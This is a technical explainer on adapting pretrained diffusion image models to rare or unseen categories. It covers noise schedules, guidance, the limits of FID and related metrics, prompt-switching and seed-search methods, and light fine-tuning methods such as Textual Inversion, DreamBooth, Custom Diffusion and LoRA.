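# Adapting Pretrained Diffusion Models to New Categories of Images with Light Fine-Tuning

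## What is a pretrained diffusion model, and when is a category new to it?

A diffusion model makes images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It uses a neural network, called the denoiser, that has learned from a large collection of pictures to estimate which part of a noisy image is noise. Text-to-image systems such as FLUX and Seedream work this way. A pretrained diffusion model is one whose developers have already trained the denoiser and saved its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

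Training a diffusion model from scratch takes a lot of computation. In *DiffFit*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimate that training DiT-XL/2, which generates images of the 1,000 classes in the photo collection ImageNet, would take one V100 graphics processor 950 days. Someone who wants pictures of fungi, or of one particular dog, will therefore usually adapt an existing model. The model before any adaptation is the base model. The images its developers trained it on are the source data, and the new images are the target data. How much of the model has to change, and how much computation that takes, depends a good deal on what "new" means, and the word covers at least five situations.

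### Adding noise and taking it away

Most later work builds on the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x_0, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and draw a grid e of the same size from pure Gaussian noise. Then blend the two:

x_t = sqrt(a_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 - a_t) e

The index t is the noise level, and a_t is a number, fixed in advance, that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. When a_t is 0.5, the image and the noise each get a weight of √0.5, or about 0.71. The square roots keep the overall spread of values roughly constant, so a heavily noised image is no brighter and has no more contrast than a clean one. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels, with a_t ending at about 0.00004. At that level the image's weight is about 0.006, and the result looks like static.

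The denoiser f receives x_t and t and returns an estimate of e. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate:

L = average of || e - f(x_t, t) ||^2

The average runs over images, noise levels and draws of noise. A single training step picks an image, picks a level, blends in fresh noise, compares the estimate with the noise that went in, and nudges the weights to shrink the difference. Since the blending formula can be solved for x_0, an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture:

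estimate of x_0 = (x_t - sqrt(1 - a_t) f(x_t, t)) / sqrt(a_t)

Denoising is close to retouching at low noise, but at high noise the input hardly constrains the output, so the denoiser relies on what its source images generally look like. A missing category should therefore hurt most at high noise. The high noise levels also matter for image quality. The formal derivation gives each noise level its own weight in the loss. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which shifted the emphasis of training towards the noisier levels and cut FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) from 13.51 to 3.17 on a collection of tiny photographs.

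To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at the highest level. At each level, the denoiser estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and moves down one level, until it reaches level zero. Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 passes per image; Xie and colleagues used 50 in their adaptation tests. Many current models mix image and noise along a straight line, x_t = t x_0 + (1 - t) e, where t now runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean image. Their denoisers do the same job but may predict the clean image, or the direction from noise to image, instead of the noise.

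Running the diffusion process on every pixel of a large image is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that the strongest pixel models of the time took 150 to 1,000 V100 days to train. They first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and a decoder network turns the grid back into an image. The diffusion process then runs on the grids. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid, and x_0 in the formulas stands for that grid.

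Diffusion transformers, the family that includes DiT-XL/2, still train mostly in such a compressed or "latent" space, according to *Scale as a Modality* (2026). Training directly on pixels is becoming popular again, though. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture both ways on the same data, and the latent version stayed ahead throughout. But when they converted a finished latent model to pixels in a later stage of training, it matched or beat the original and ran three to five times faster.

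Compressing images with a fixed autoencoder can discard fine detail that the diffusion model cannot recover, as Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*. This can limit adaptation to new categories: if the encoder blurs the gills that distinguish two fungi, training the denoiser cannot restore them.

### Labels, prompts and guidance

A model of this kind generates images that resemble its source data. To let users choose what it generates, developers give the denoiser another input, the condition c. In DiT-XL/2, the condition is a class label. The model has a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of its 1,000 classes, and it feeds the matching embedding into every block of the network together with the noise level. A new class has no embedding, so whoever adapts the model has to train one.

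In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, which the denoiser uses through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues write this as softmax(QK^T / sqrt(d)) V. Each position in the image grid supplies a query Q, and each piece of the prompt supplies a key K and a value V. The position takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. Dividing by sqrt(d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the match scores in a workable range. Unlike a table of labels, a prompt can contain any words, so getting an image for "pangolin" is not evidence that the model's training data included one.

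In practice the condition alone gives weak results, and nearly all models get an extra push at generation time. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with c and without it. A blanking rate of 10% is now typical, according to Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Guidance*. At each generation step the program computes both estimates and combines them:

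guided estimate = f(x_t, t) + w (f(x_t, t, c) - f(x_t, t))

With a guidance weight w of 0 the model ignores the condition, and with 1 it follows the condition as trained. Above 1 it overshoots, moving away from what it would have drawn without any request. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as 1 + w times the conditional estimate minus w times the unconditional one, so their 0.5 is 1.5 here.)

Stronger guidance reduces variety. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared DiT-XL/2 at guidance weights of 1.5 and 4 and found that the stronger setting fooled human judges more often but produced much more uniform pictures within each class. Guidance also has a large effect on scores. Zhong and colleagues adapted DiT-XL/2 to photographs of birds and measured an FID of 9.81 without guidance and 5.37 with a guidance weight of 1.5,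 using the same adapted model. Two adapted models are therefore comparable only if both use the same guidance.

Full fine-tuning, one of two broad ways to adapt such a model, continues training on the target data with every weight free to change. For DiT-XL/2, that means training about 674 million weights and keeping a separate copy of all of them for each new dataset.

Light fine-tuning, also called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small share of the weights, or a few added ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. For instance, the DiffFit method trains 0.12% of the weights of DiT-XL/2 and takes about half as long as full fine-tuning.

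### Five meanings of "new"

Suppose the owner of a malamute wants pictures of their own dog. ImageNet has a malamute class, so a model trained on it can already draw the breed, and only the individual dog is new. Teaching a text-to-image model one object, person or style from a handful of images is called personalization.

A category can also be present in the source data but rare. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) grouped patients in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, by their combination of age, sex and race. The rarest groups had between 47 and 92 training images each.

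In another part of the same study, the researchers created unfamiliar combinations of patient traits. They deleted every X-ray of Asian women over 80 from one version of the training set. The remaining X-rays still included women, Asian patients and people over 80, but no one who was all three.

In this report, a category is unseen only if the source data contains no examples of it. The 1,000-class ImageNet set dates from 2012, and fidget spinners became a common toy in 2017, so that set is very unlikely to include any. A model trained only on that set has still learned from thousands of photographs of other small manufactured objects, which may help it adapt.

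Finally, the type of image may be new. A chest X-ray, unlike a photo of a spinner, is a new type of image for a model trained on photographs. Its greys show how much radiation passed through the body, so the usual rules of light and shadow do not apply.

Success with the malamute is poor evidence that a method will work on the spinner, or that one that works on the spinner will work on X-rays. The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Xie and colleagues use "domain" for food photographs, paintings, and larger versions of ImageNet's own pictures.

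Researchers can check whether a category was absent from ImageNet because the dataset is fixed, and its class list and roughly 1.3 million training images are public. Zhong and colleagues state in one line that DF-20M, a collection of Danish fungi, has no overlap with ImageNet, but ImageNet's class list includes agarics and boletes, so such claims need checking. Each photograph has only one label and may show other things, so a thorough check requires searching the images as well as the class list. The surest method is to remove the category and train again, though few people can afford to do this with a large base model. Ibrahim and colleagues did it by removing eight patient groups from each of two training sets and training 18 generators on what was left.

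With web-scale data, the check is mostly impractical. Jiang and colleagues trained on more than 20 billion image-caption pairs. A person looking at one pair per second would need over 600 years. Software can search faster, but it needs access to the images, and captions leave out most of what a picture contains. If developers do not disclose their data, outsiders can judge only from the model's output. A bad drawing of a pangolin could mean that the training data had no pangolins, a few, or many with captions that said "animal". The autoencoder and the text encoder complicate the check further, because each may have its own training data. For such models, "unseen" is nearly always an assumption. The main exception is something that did not exist when the developers collected the data.

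### How researchers score the result

The score in almost every paper is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep the 2,048 numbers that the network computes for each image just before it names a class. They summarise each set of images by the mean m of these numbers and by their covariance matrix S, which records how the numbers vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

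FID = || m_r - m_g ||^2 + Tr( S_r + S_g - 2 (S_r S_g)^(1/2) )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of zero means that the means and covariances agree. It does not mean that the images do. Two very different sets can share both, and Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, show how to exploit this to lower FID without visibly changing the pictures. The choice of real images matters as well: the model that Ho and colleagues scored at 3.17 against its training images scored 5.24 against a test set.

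A worse problem for new categories is that Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, so FID can be weak on the same categories as the base model. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influence FID and found that, in photographs of faces, those parts were typically not on the face. They also had more than 1,000 people judge whether images from 41 generators were real or fake. Except on the simplest dataset, scores based on Inception features did not correlate strongly with these judgments, and FID ranked diffusion models below an older type of generator that people found less realistic.

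Small test sets make the Fréchet Inception Distance even less reliable. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features is incomplete when it is computed from 2,048 images or fewer. The usual practice is to use 10,000 or 50,000 images, but a new category may have only 60. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, the systematic error of the usual estimate can grow as d^2/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. They also point to a constructed example in which the estimate consistently ranks two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples. Using the same number of images for every model does not fully solve the problem because, as *HistoFID* (2026) notes, the size of the error depends on the model.

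Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effect directly. They kept the generator and the pool of images fixed and computed the distance on smaller and smaller samples, using features from a network trained on radiology images. Compared with 600 images, the distance rose by 12% at 150 images and by 25% at 60. The error was much the same for all the generators they tested, and correcting for it left the winner unchanged in at least 41 of 42 patient groups. Comparisons between groups were misleading, however. The groups they had deleted from training scored about 13% better than the well-represented ones, possibly because a narrow group is easier to match. The safe comparison is between models on the same category, with the same number of images. The FIDs of 5.37 for birds and 19.94 for paintings that Zhong and colleagues report therefore don't show that the model is better at birds.

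KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, starts from the same features but needs no covariance matrix. It adds the average similarity between pairs of real images to the average similarity between pairs of generated images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs of one real and one generated image. The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average at any sample size. As the X-ray samples shrank, KID drifted by at most half a per cent on average. A single estimate from 60 images can still be much too high or too low, and standard KID can't detect differences that Inception-v3's features don't capture.

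Stein and colleagues recommend keeping the Fréchet formula but computing it on features from DINOv2, a network that learned from a large and varied image collection without labels. This brought the ranking of models back in line with human judgement. The formula's small-sample error remains, and the distances are on a different scale. For the same models on one benchmark, Zhong and colleagues report an average FID of 13.69 and an average DINOv2 distance of 363.58. For an unusual type of image, features from a specialist network may give a better evaluation, and using them can change the results. Ibrahim and colleagues' own generator scored best on all 16 deleted patient groups with radiology features, but on 12 with Inception features.

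These methods don't work for a single malamute with five photographs, so personalization studies compare images one pair at a time. They measure the cosine between the feature vectors of a generated image and a reference photograph, using either DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) or CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They also use CLIP to measure the cosine between a generated image and its prompt, which indicates whether the model still follows the prompt. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP features concentrate on the main objects, because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. A similar dog may therefore score nearly as well as the right one. DINO was trained without captions and tends to give lower scores to a similar but different individual. Both image-to-image scores increase when the pose or background matches, and both are highest for an exact copy of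 the reference photograph. Neither score drops if the model produces the same good picture every time.

Distances between sets of images also do not guard against copying. Stein and colleagues tested three scores designed to detect it, found none reliable, and advise searching for copied images directly. Human judges remain the most trusted check on realism, and they do not always see a clear advantage in the generator with the better score. In a blinded test on the deleted patient groups, two radiologists rated Ibrahim and colleagues' generator only 0.04 points above the next best for realism on a five-point scale, although the generator's average distance was lower in every group.

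## What can a model draw of a category it has rarely or never seen?

DiT-XL/2 has no label for a fidget spinner, so users cannot request one. A text-to-image model, however, returns an image for any prompt, so researchers can measure how well it draws things that were rare in its pretraining data. If the model can already produce a category but rarely does, a better way of prompting it may be enough; otherwise, adaptation has to add the missing ability.

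### Counting images until a likeness appears

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, asked how many training images of a person, or of a painter's work, a model needs before its own pictures recognisably resemble them. They call this number the imitation threshold. The direct way to find it is to train the same model repeatedly, changing only how many of those images the training data contains. With 100,000 images of a concept available, a binary search would need about 17 training runs, and they put the cost at $10 million.

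They compared many concepts within one finished model instead. Stable Diffusion suits this approach because its training images come from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The researchers used three versions of the model and four sets of 400 names each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. The number of images per name in LAION ranges from zero to hundreds of thousands.

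To count a person's images, they searched the captions for the name and then compared the faces in those images with up to ten verified photographs. The comparison matters because, on average, only 60% of the images whose caption mentioned a concept showed it. They then generated 1,000 images per name, using five prompts and 200 random starting noises for each. A face-recognition network, or a network trained to compare painting styles, turned each picture into a list of features. The imitation score is the average cosine between the features of the generated images and those of the ten most similar training images. Finally, they sorted the names from rarest to most common, used a standard algorithm to find where the average score shifts, and took the first shift as the threshold.

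The first version of the study gave a range of 200 to 600 images, although its individual estimates ran from 112 to 527. A retitled version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* by Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), added a fourth model and averaged each estimate over 1,000 random subsets of the names. It gives a range of 200 to 700, with individual estimates from 208 to 626. The estimate for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 rose from 112 to 304, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than any single estimate.

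People broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their verdict matched whether the celebrity was above or below the threshold in 82.5% of cases. But the threshold for "imitation" is low. Verma and colleagues required a cosine of 0.46 to judge that two photographs showed the same person, while politicians above the threshold in Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average imitation score of 0.26. That average includes failed pictures, but it suggests that at the threshold the model is starting to produce a resemblance and can't yet produce a reliable portrait.

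### Three assumptions and a direct test

Comparing different people instead of retraining the model requires three assumptions. First, the concepts in a set are interchangeable, so a painter with 300 training images gets the same score that any other painter in the set would get with 300. Second, nothing else influences both the number of training images and the score. Third, every image of a concept contributes equally to learning it.

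Verma and colleagues report support for all three, but some of it is weak. To test interchangeability, they took pairs of concepts whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and found average score differences within 0.01 of zero. But positive and negative differences can cancel out, so the average could be near zero even if individual painters differed widely.

To test whether each photograph contributes equally, they fine-tuned a model on 20 random draws of 400 photographs of the same person, and the scores barely changed between draws. Draws of that size will all contain much the same mix of useful and useless photographs, so the test cannot show whether some photographs help more than others. The study's outliers suggest that some do. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model does not reproduce her face.

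Fame could also distort the comparison. The text encoder in the first Stable Diffusion series comes from CLIP, which was trained on a separate web collection. Someone with many pictures in LAION probably had many in that collection too, so some of the apparent effect of LAION images may come from the encoder.

The best evidence is an experiment in which the researchers controlled how many photographs of each person the model was trained on. They chose ten politicians who became prominent after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. For each one, they mixed between 50 and 800 photographs with random LAION images to make a set of 10,000, then fine-tuned the model on it in a single pass. The average imitation score was 0.07 with 50 photographs, 0.16 with 100, and 0.21 with 200. At 250 photographs it reached 0.26, the level of politicians above the original threshold of 234, which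 came from comparing names within the unmodified model.

That is close agreement, but the politicians' absence from the source data is only inferred from dates. One of the ten, Sébastien Lecornu, had held posts in the French government since 2017, so he may have been rare in the data rather than absent. The scores also climb fairly steadily, with no jump at 250, and reach 0.36 at 700 photographs. An average over ten people could hide a jump for each individual, but these figures look more like a gradual rise with a cutoff placed on it than a sudden change. The 250 figure is also not a minimum for fine-tuning in general, because each photograph was used only once in training.

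### Ten times the images for each equal gain

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, also found a slope. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each one occurred in five large training collections. An image counted only if both its caption and an image-tagging network indicated the concept. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of that count n:

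performance ≈ a + b log10(n)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Going from 100 images to 1,000 brings the same gain as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

The study's evidence is stronger for CLIP models, which match images to text, than for models that generate images. Across ten CLIP models, accuracy on 17 classification datasets and two caption-matching datasets followed the logarithmic pattern. Common concepts may have more near-copies of the test images in the training data. To check whether this explained the pattern, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and trained CLIP again. Frequency still predicted the retrained model's performance.

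For image generation, the researchers tested 24 text-to-image models, most of them variants of Stable Diffusion, on prompts from eight datasets. Their main result uses an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, which also rose with the logarithm of the count. But an attractive picture of the wrong animal can score well. They also used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its prompt, and collected human ratings, and they report similar trends for both. The same study found that CLIP was worse at recognising rare concepts, so its scores are less reliable here than the human ratings.

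The formula is also undefined when n is zero, because zero has no logarithm. It therefore applies to rare categories but not to absent ones.

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, checked more directly whether the right object appeared. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt, and ran the images through a classifier that correctly labels 88.2% of real test photographs. For the quarter of classes that occur least often in LAION captions, the classifier recognised only about half of the generated images. "Pay phone" and "oxygen mask" were among the failures.

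Most of these classes were not especially rare. Results were poor for classes with fewer than about 10,000 examples, but many of the failing classes had thousands, well above the few hundred images in the imitation study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts phrases in captions and the other counts verified pictures, and producing a correct object in most images is a stricter test than producing a first resemblance. Samuel and colleagues were still puzzled that thousands of examples were too few, and suspected that the model could draw these things after all.

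### Searching for a better starting noise

They hypothesize that success with a rare category depends on the random noise from which generation starts. Training pairs a common category such as "dog" with a huge variety of noise, so the model learns to produce a good dog from almost any starting point. A rare category is paired with much less, so the model may produce a good pay phone from some starting points and fail from most others. If so, the remedy is to find a good starting point, and the weights don't need to change.

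The method, SeedSelect, needs a few reference photographs of the category, typically three to five. The program generates an image from random noise and measures two distances. One is between the CLIP features of the generated image and the average CLIP features of the references. The other is between the compressed grid of the generated image and the compressed grid of each reference, averaged over the references. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum:

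L = λ L_semantic + (1 - λ) L_appearance

The weight λ sets the balance between showing the right kind of object and looking natural. The program traces this loss back through all the denoising steps to find how each number in the starting noise affects it, adjusts the noise slightly, and generates again. It stops when the loss no longer improves. One image takes one to four minutes on an A100 GPU. A shortcut reduces this to seconds by first finding one good starting noise for the whole reference set and then refining it for random subsets.

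SeedSelect made the generated objects more recognisable on ImageNet and on two datasets with many rare species, CUB (birds) and iNaturalist. Samuel and colleagues used up to 50 reference images per class in these tests, rather than the method's usual handful. Human raters also judged the results more faithful than those of competing methods. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 6.5 against 6.4 for plain Stable Diffusion. A fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion scored 10.2.

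Since the weights never changed, the unmodified denoiser must be able to produce these pictures. The model may have already learned what "pay phone" means and only needed a better start, or the search may have supplied much of the information about the object. For a 512 × 512 picture, Stable Diffusion's starting noise is a grid of 16,384 numbers, and the search adjusts all of them using photographs of the object. A flexible denoiser might draw a passable pay phone from well-chosen noise even if its training had included none. Testing which explanation is right would require retraining a model without the category, the same expensive experiment that the imitation study avoided.

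### Starting from a common relative

Another group of methods needs no reference photographs. R2F, short for Rare-to-Frequent, has the language model GPT-4o replace a rare phrase with a more common one, so that "a hairy frog" becomes "a hairy animal". The denoiser then alternates between the two prompts in the early steps and uses only the original prompt for the rest. GPT-4o also rates from 1 to 5 how much visual detail the concept needs, and a fixed table converts that rating to the step where the alternation ends.

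The common prompt thus acts at high noise, where a missing category should hurt most. It helps the denoiser form a hairy body, which the rare prompt then turns into a frog.

Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost*, offer a mathematical justification. A denoiser's noise estimate is, apart from its sign and scale, the direction in which the picture becomes more probable under the prompt. Suppose the log-probabilities under the rare and frequent prompts differ only by a small, smooth function η:

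log p(x | rare) = log p(x | frequent) + η(x)

The direction of steepest increase is then almost the same for both prompts, so the frequent prompt can replace the rare one. This assumption is fairly strong because it requires the two prompts to describe similar pictures and the sets of pictures that fit them to overlap.

Their own method, RAP, uses this idea to decide when to change prompts. At each step, it compares the noise estimates for the current prompt c_k and the next one:

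difference = || f(x_t, t, c_k) - f(x_t, t, c_(k+1)) || / || f(x_t, t, c_k) ||

When the difference falls below a set limit (0.04 for Stable Diffusion 3, 0.08 for Sana), the program moves on to the next prompt. For "a horned elephant", switching too early may leave out the horns, and switching too late may leave out the elephant. RAP also smooths the alternation. It takes a trial step with the frequent prompt, computes the rare prompt's noise estimate at the point it reaches, then goes back and uses that estimate for the actual step.

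The standard test is RareBench, a set of 320 prompts in eight groups, for which GPT-4o scores how well each picture matches its prompt. Ruan and colleagues ran the plain models, R2F and RAP with five random seeds each. Averaged over the eight groups, their scores are:

| Base model | Plain prompt | R2F | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| Sana | 59.9 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
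| FLUX.1-dev | 52.9 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

Prompt switching clearly helps two of the three models, but on FLUX neither method beat the plain prompt on average. The largest gain for Stable Diffusion 3 came on single objects with an unusual property, where R2F raised the score from 48.5 to 73.0. Choosing the moment of the switch more carefully made little difference on the two models that improved, since RAP led R2F by about half a point, while scores within a single group often varied by several points from seed to seed.

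Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, report a larger improvement. On Stable Diffusion 3, they list average RareBench scores of 61.5 for the plain prompt, 75.7 for R2F and 83.1 for their method. ADAPT times the switch by how strongly the image attends to each word of the prompt, which removes the random variation in GPT-4o's ratings. It also changes the prompt's summary vector, a single list of numbers that represents the whole text. With r for the rare prompt's vector and f for the frequent one's, it computes

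d = r - (f · r / ||f||^2) f

This removes the part of r that points in the same direction as f. For the hairy frog, the remainder should be mostly "frog". ADAPT blends this remainder into the frequent prompt's vector throughout generation. A third component adds a push towards the unusual attribute, such as "made of steel", inside the attention layers.

Most of the gain seems to come from the vector. That change alone raised the score from 75.7 to 79.8, while adding the new timing raised it only to 80.7. All three components together gave 83.1. However, the comparison with R2F is less reliable than it looks, because Lee and colleagues list 75.7 for R2F on Stable Diffusion 3, while Ruan and colleagues measured 61.3. That 14.4-point difference is about twice ADAPT's lead, so the size of the lead needs to be confirmed under identical conditions.

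### What is left when there were no examples

RareBench's prompts describe odd combinations of familiar things, such as a banana-shaped car. Any large text-to-image model has learned from plenty of bananas and cars, so the RareBench results provide little evidence about rare categories. Of the methods here, SeedSelect is the one that researchers tested on single categories that are rare, such as uncommon species of bird.

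If a text-to-image model's source data ends before the fidget spinner existed, prompt switching will probably produce some other toy, perhaps a spinning top. Starting from "a small plastic toy" could give a convincing toy, but the later steps depend on the words "fidget spinner", which the model has never seen paired with a picture of one. Ruan and colleagues leave unseen concepts to future work. A user could instead describe three rounded arms around a central bearing, so that the model only has to combine familiar parts in an unusual way. That may work for a spinner, but it is less promising for a fungus that differs from similar species in the texture of its gills, or for a chest X-ray, where the unfamiliar part is hard to put into words.

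SeedSelect could in principle steer the model towards photographs of a fidget spinner, if the denoiser is flexible enough to draw one. But the search doesn't train the model to connect the name with the object, so the next user who types "fidget spinner" gets the same wrong toy. Every correct picture needs reference photographs and another search.

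## How do light fine-tuning methods change the model?

Unlike SeedSelect's search, fine-tuning stores new parameter values, so a word or label can produce the new category from then on. The methods below all train on the target images with the base model's denoising loss, but they differ in which parameters they update. The lightest updates a few hundred and the heaviest updates all of them. The count is a poor guide to what a method can do, because updating 1,152 biases allows quite different changes from updating 1,152 scale factors.

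### A new word for an unchanged model

A text encoder first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with an embedding from a lookup table. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) add one entry to that table and train only that entry. In their method, called Textual Inversion, the entry stands for a new word, S*, and its embedding starts as a copy of the one for a rough description such as "cat". They then train it for 5,000 steps on three to five photographs paired with stock prompts such as "a photo of S*". In the first Stable Diffusion models, a word embedding has 768 numbers, so the stored result takes about 3 kilobytes. Users can then put S* into any prompt.

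Training finds a new input and leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the model can draw only what some input could already have made it draw. The embedding can still express more than existing words do, because it can take values that belong to none of them. Gal and colleagues found that S* captured details, such as the colour pattern on a teapot, that written descriptions of up to 30 words missed. The malamute's owner may therefore get a fair likeness of the dog. For a model that has never seen a fidget spinner, the method works only if some embedding would already make the denoiser draw one.

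Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, give this limit as a reason to train the weights as well. On Stable Diffusion, their method produced pictures closer to the real subject than Textual Inversion did, with a DINO similarity of 0.67 compared with 0.57. This result fits their explanation, but Textual Inversion may also have failed to find the best embedding.

### Training every weight, or only those that read the prompt

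DreamBooth trains every layer of the denoiser on three to five photographs, all with a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare identifier. Ruiz and colleagues choose the identifier from rare entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. They avoid ordinary words such as "unique" because the model would first have to unlearn their meaning. They also avoid random strings such as "xxy5syt00" because the tokenizer may split them into single letters, which also have strong learned associations. The class noun "dog" connects the identifier to what the model has learned about dogs, and leaving it out made training slower and the results worse.

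About 1,000 training steps are enough, which takes five minutes on an A100 GPU, but storage is a problem. Xie and colleagues count 859 million weights to store for one subject in Stable Diffusion, and a full file takes 3.66 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning every weight can in principle make the network compute any function its architecture allows, including one that draws fidget spinners. It can also damage what the model could do before, so DreamBooth adds a second term to its loss to keep "dog" from coming to mean only the dog in the fine-tuning images.

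Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, looked for a smaller set of weights to train. They fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion on pictures of moongates, the circular gateways of Chinese gardens, and measured how far each layer moved relative to its starting size:

change in a layer = || new weights - old weights || / || old weights ||

The cross-attention layers, which hold only 5% of the weights, changed the most during fine-tuning. A large change does not prove that a layer matters, but these layers are also a reasonable choice because the prompt enters Stable Diffusion's denoiser only through the two matrices that produce their keys and values. Those matrices therefore determine what each word contributes to the picture.

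Custom Diffusion trains the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer, together with the embedding of a new word. It changes about 3% of the weights and stores 75 megabytes. Unlike Textual Inversion, it can adjust the new word's effect separately in each layer, including in ways that no embedding could achieve through the original matrices. However, the layers that turn these effects into shapes and textures stay frozen, so the model would have to build a spinner from visual features that those layers can already combine.

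Because the trained matrices act only on text, Kumari and colleagues can also merge separately trained concepts without more training. They look for one matrix W that treats the new words exactly as the fine-tuned matrices do, and ordinary captions as nearly as possible like the original matrix W_0:

minimise || W C_reg^T - W_0 C_reg^T || subject to W C^T = V

C holds the text features of the new words, V holds the outputs that the words' own fine-tuned matrices produce from those features, and C_reg holds the text features of about 1,000 random captions. The problem has an exact solution, which takes about two seconds to compute.

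### Low-rank updates

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, comes from language modelling. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from a hypothesis: although a weight matrix is large, the change that a new task requires is simple. They freeze the original matrix W_0 and add the product of two thin ones:

W = W_0 + BA

If W_0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For an input x, the layer computes W_0 x + BAx. The program multiplies the second term by a constant α/r, which reduces the need to adjust other settings when the rank changes. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model until training begins.

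In each of the r components, a row of A is a pattern to look for in the input, and the matching column of B is what the layer adds to its output, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that the update does not change the layer's output for an input that contains none of the r patterns. Unlike a new embedding, the update can create connections between input and output that the base model does not have.

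DiT-XL/2 shows how small these updates are. Its width is 1,152, which means that it describes each position in the image with 1,152 numbers, and it has 28 blocks. The matrix that produces the queries in one block has

1,152 × 1,152 = 1,327,104 weights.

A rank-8 update needs a B with 1,152 × 8 numbers and an A with 8 × 1,152:

9,216 + 9,216 = 18,432 numbers,

or 1.4% of the matrix. Updating the queries and the values in every block takes 2 × 28 of these pairs:

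56 × 18,432 = 1,032,192 numbers.

Xie and colleagues list 1.15 million trainable parameters for this set-up at rank 8. The thin matrices contain about 1.03 million of them. The remainder matches the size of the new label embeddings, which use 1,152 numbers for each of the 101 food classes and the blank label for guidance, or 117,504 in total. Doubling the rank to 16 adds another 1.03 million parameters, for a total of 2.18 million. At rank 576, the two thin matrices contain as many numbers as the full one, so there is no saving.

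Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for some language tasks on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide. This is weak evidence that so low a rank is enough for a new category of image, because an unfamiliar kind of picture may need many more new connections than rewording what a model already knows. As the rank rises, LoRA on every matrix approaches full fine-tuning, so in principle a higher rank can always add the missing connections. But Xie and colleagues got surprisingly poor results with LoRA on DiT-XL/2, and rank 16 did no better than rank 8.

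After training, the user can add BA to W_0 once and store the sum. The adapted model then runs as fast as the base model, and subtracting BA restores the original. Alternatively, a service can keep one base model in memory and load a small LoRA file for each customer. However, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a LoRA normally has to be retrained for a new base model, and proposes transferring the update instead by mapping it onto the new model's weights.

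### Inserted modules

Adapters in the older, narrower sense are small networks inserted into the large one. AdaptFormer places one beside or after the feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each position in the image separately. The module squeezes the features down to a narrow "bottleneck", applies a nonlinear function, and expands them again:

output = U g(Dx)

Here D is the matrix that narrows the features, U is the matrix that widens them, and g is the nonlinear function. With a bottleneck of 64, D, U and their biases contain 148,672 parameters. Twenty-eight of these modules and the parameters for the new labels total 4.28 million, the figure Xie and colleagues report for DiT-XL/2.

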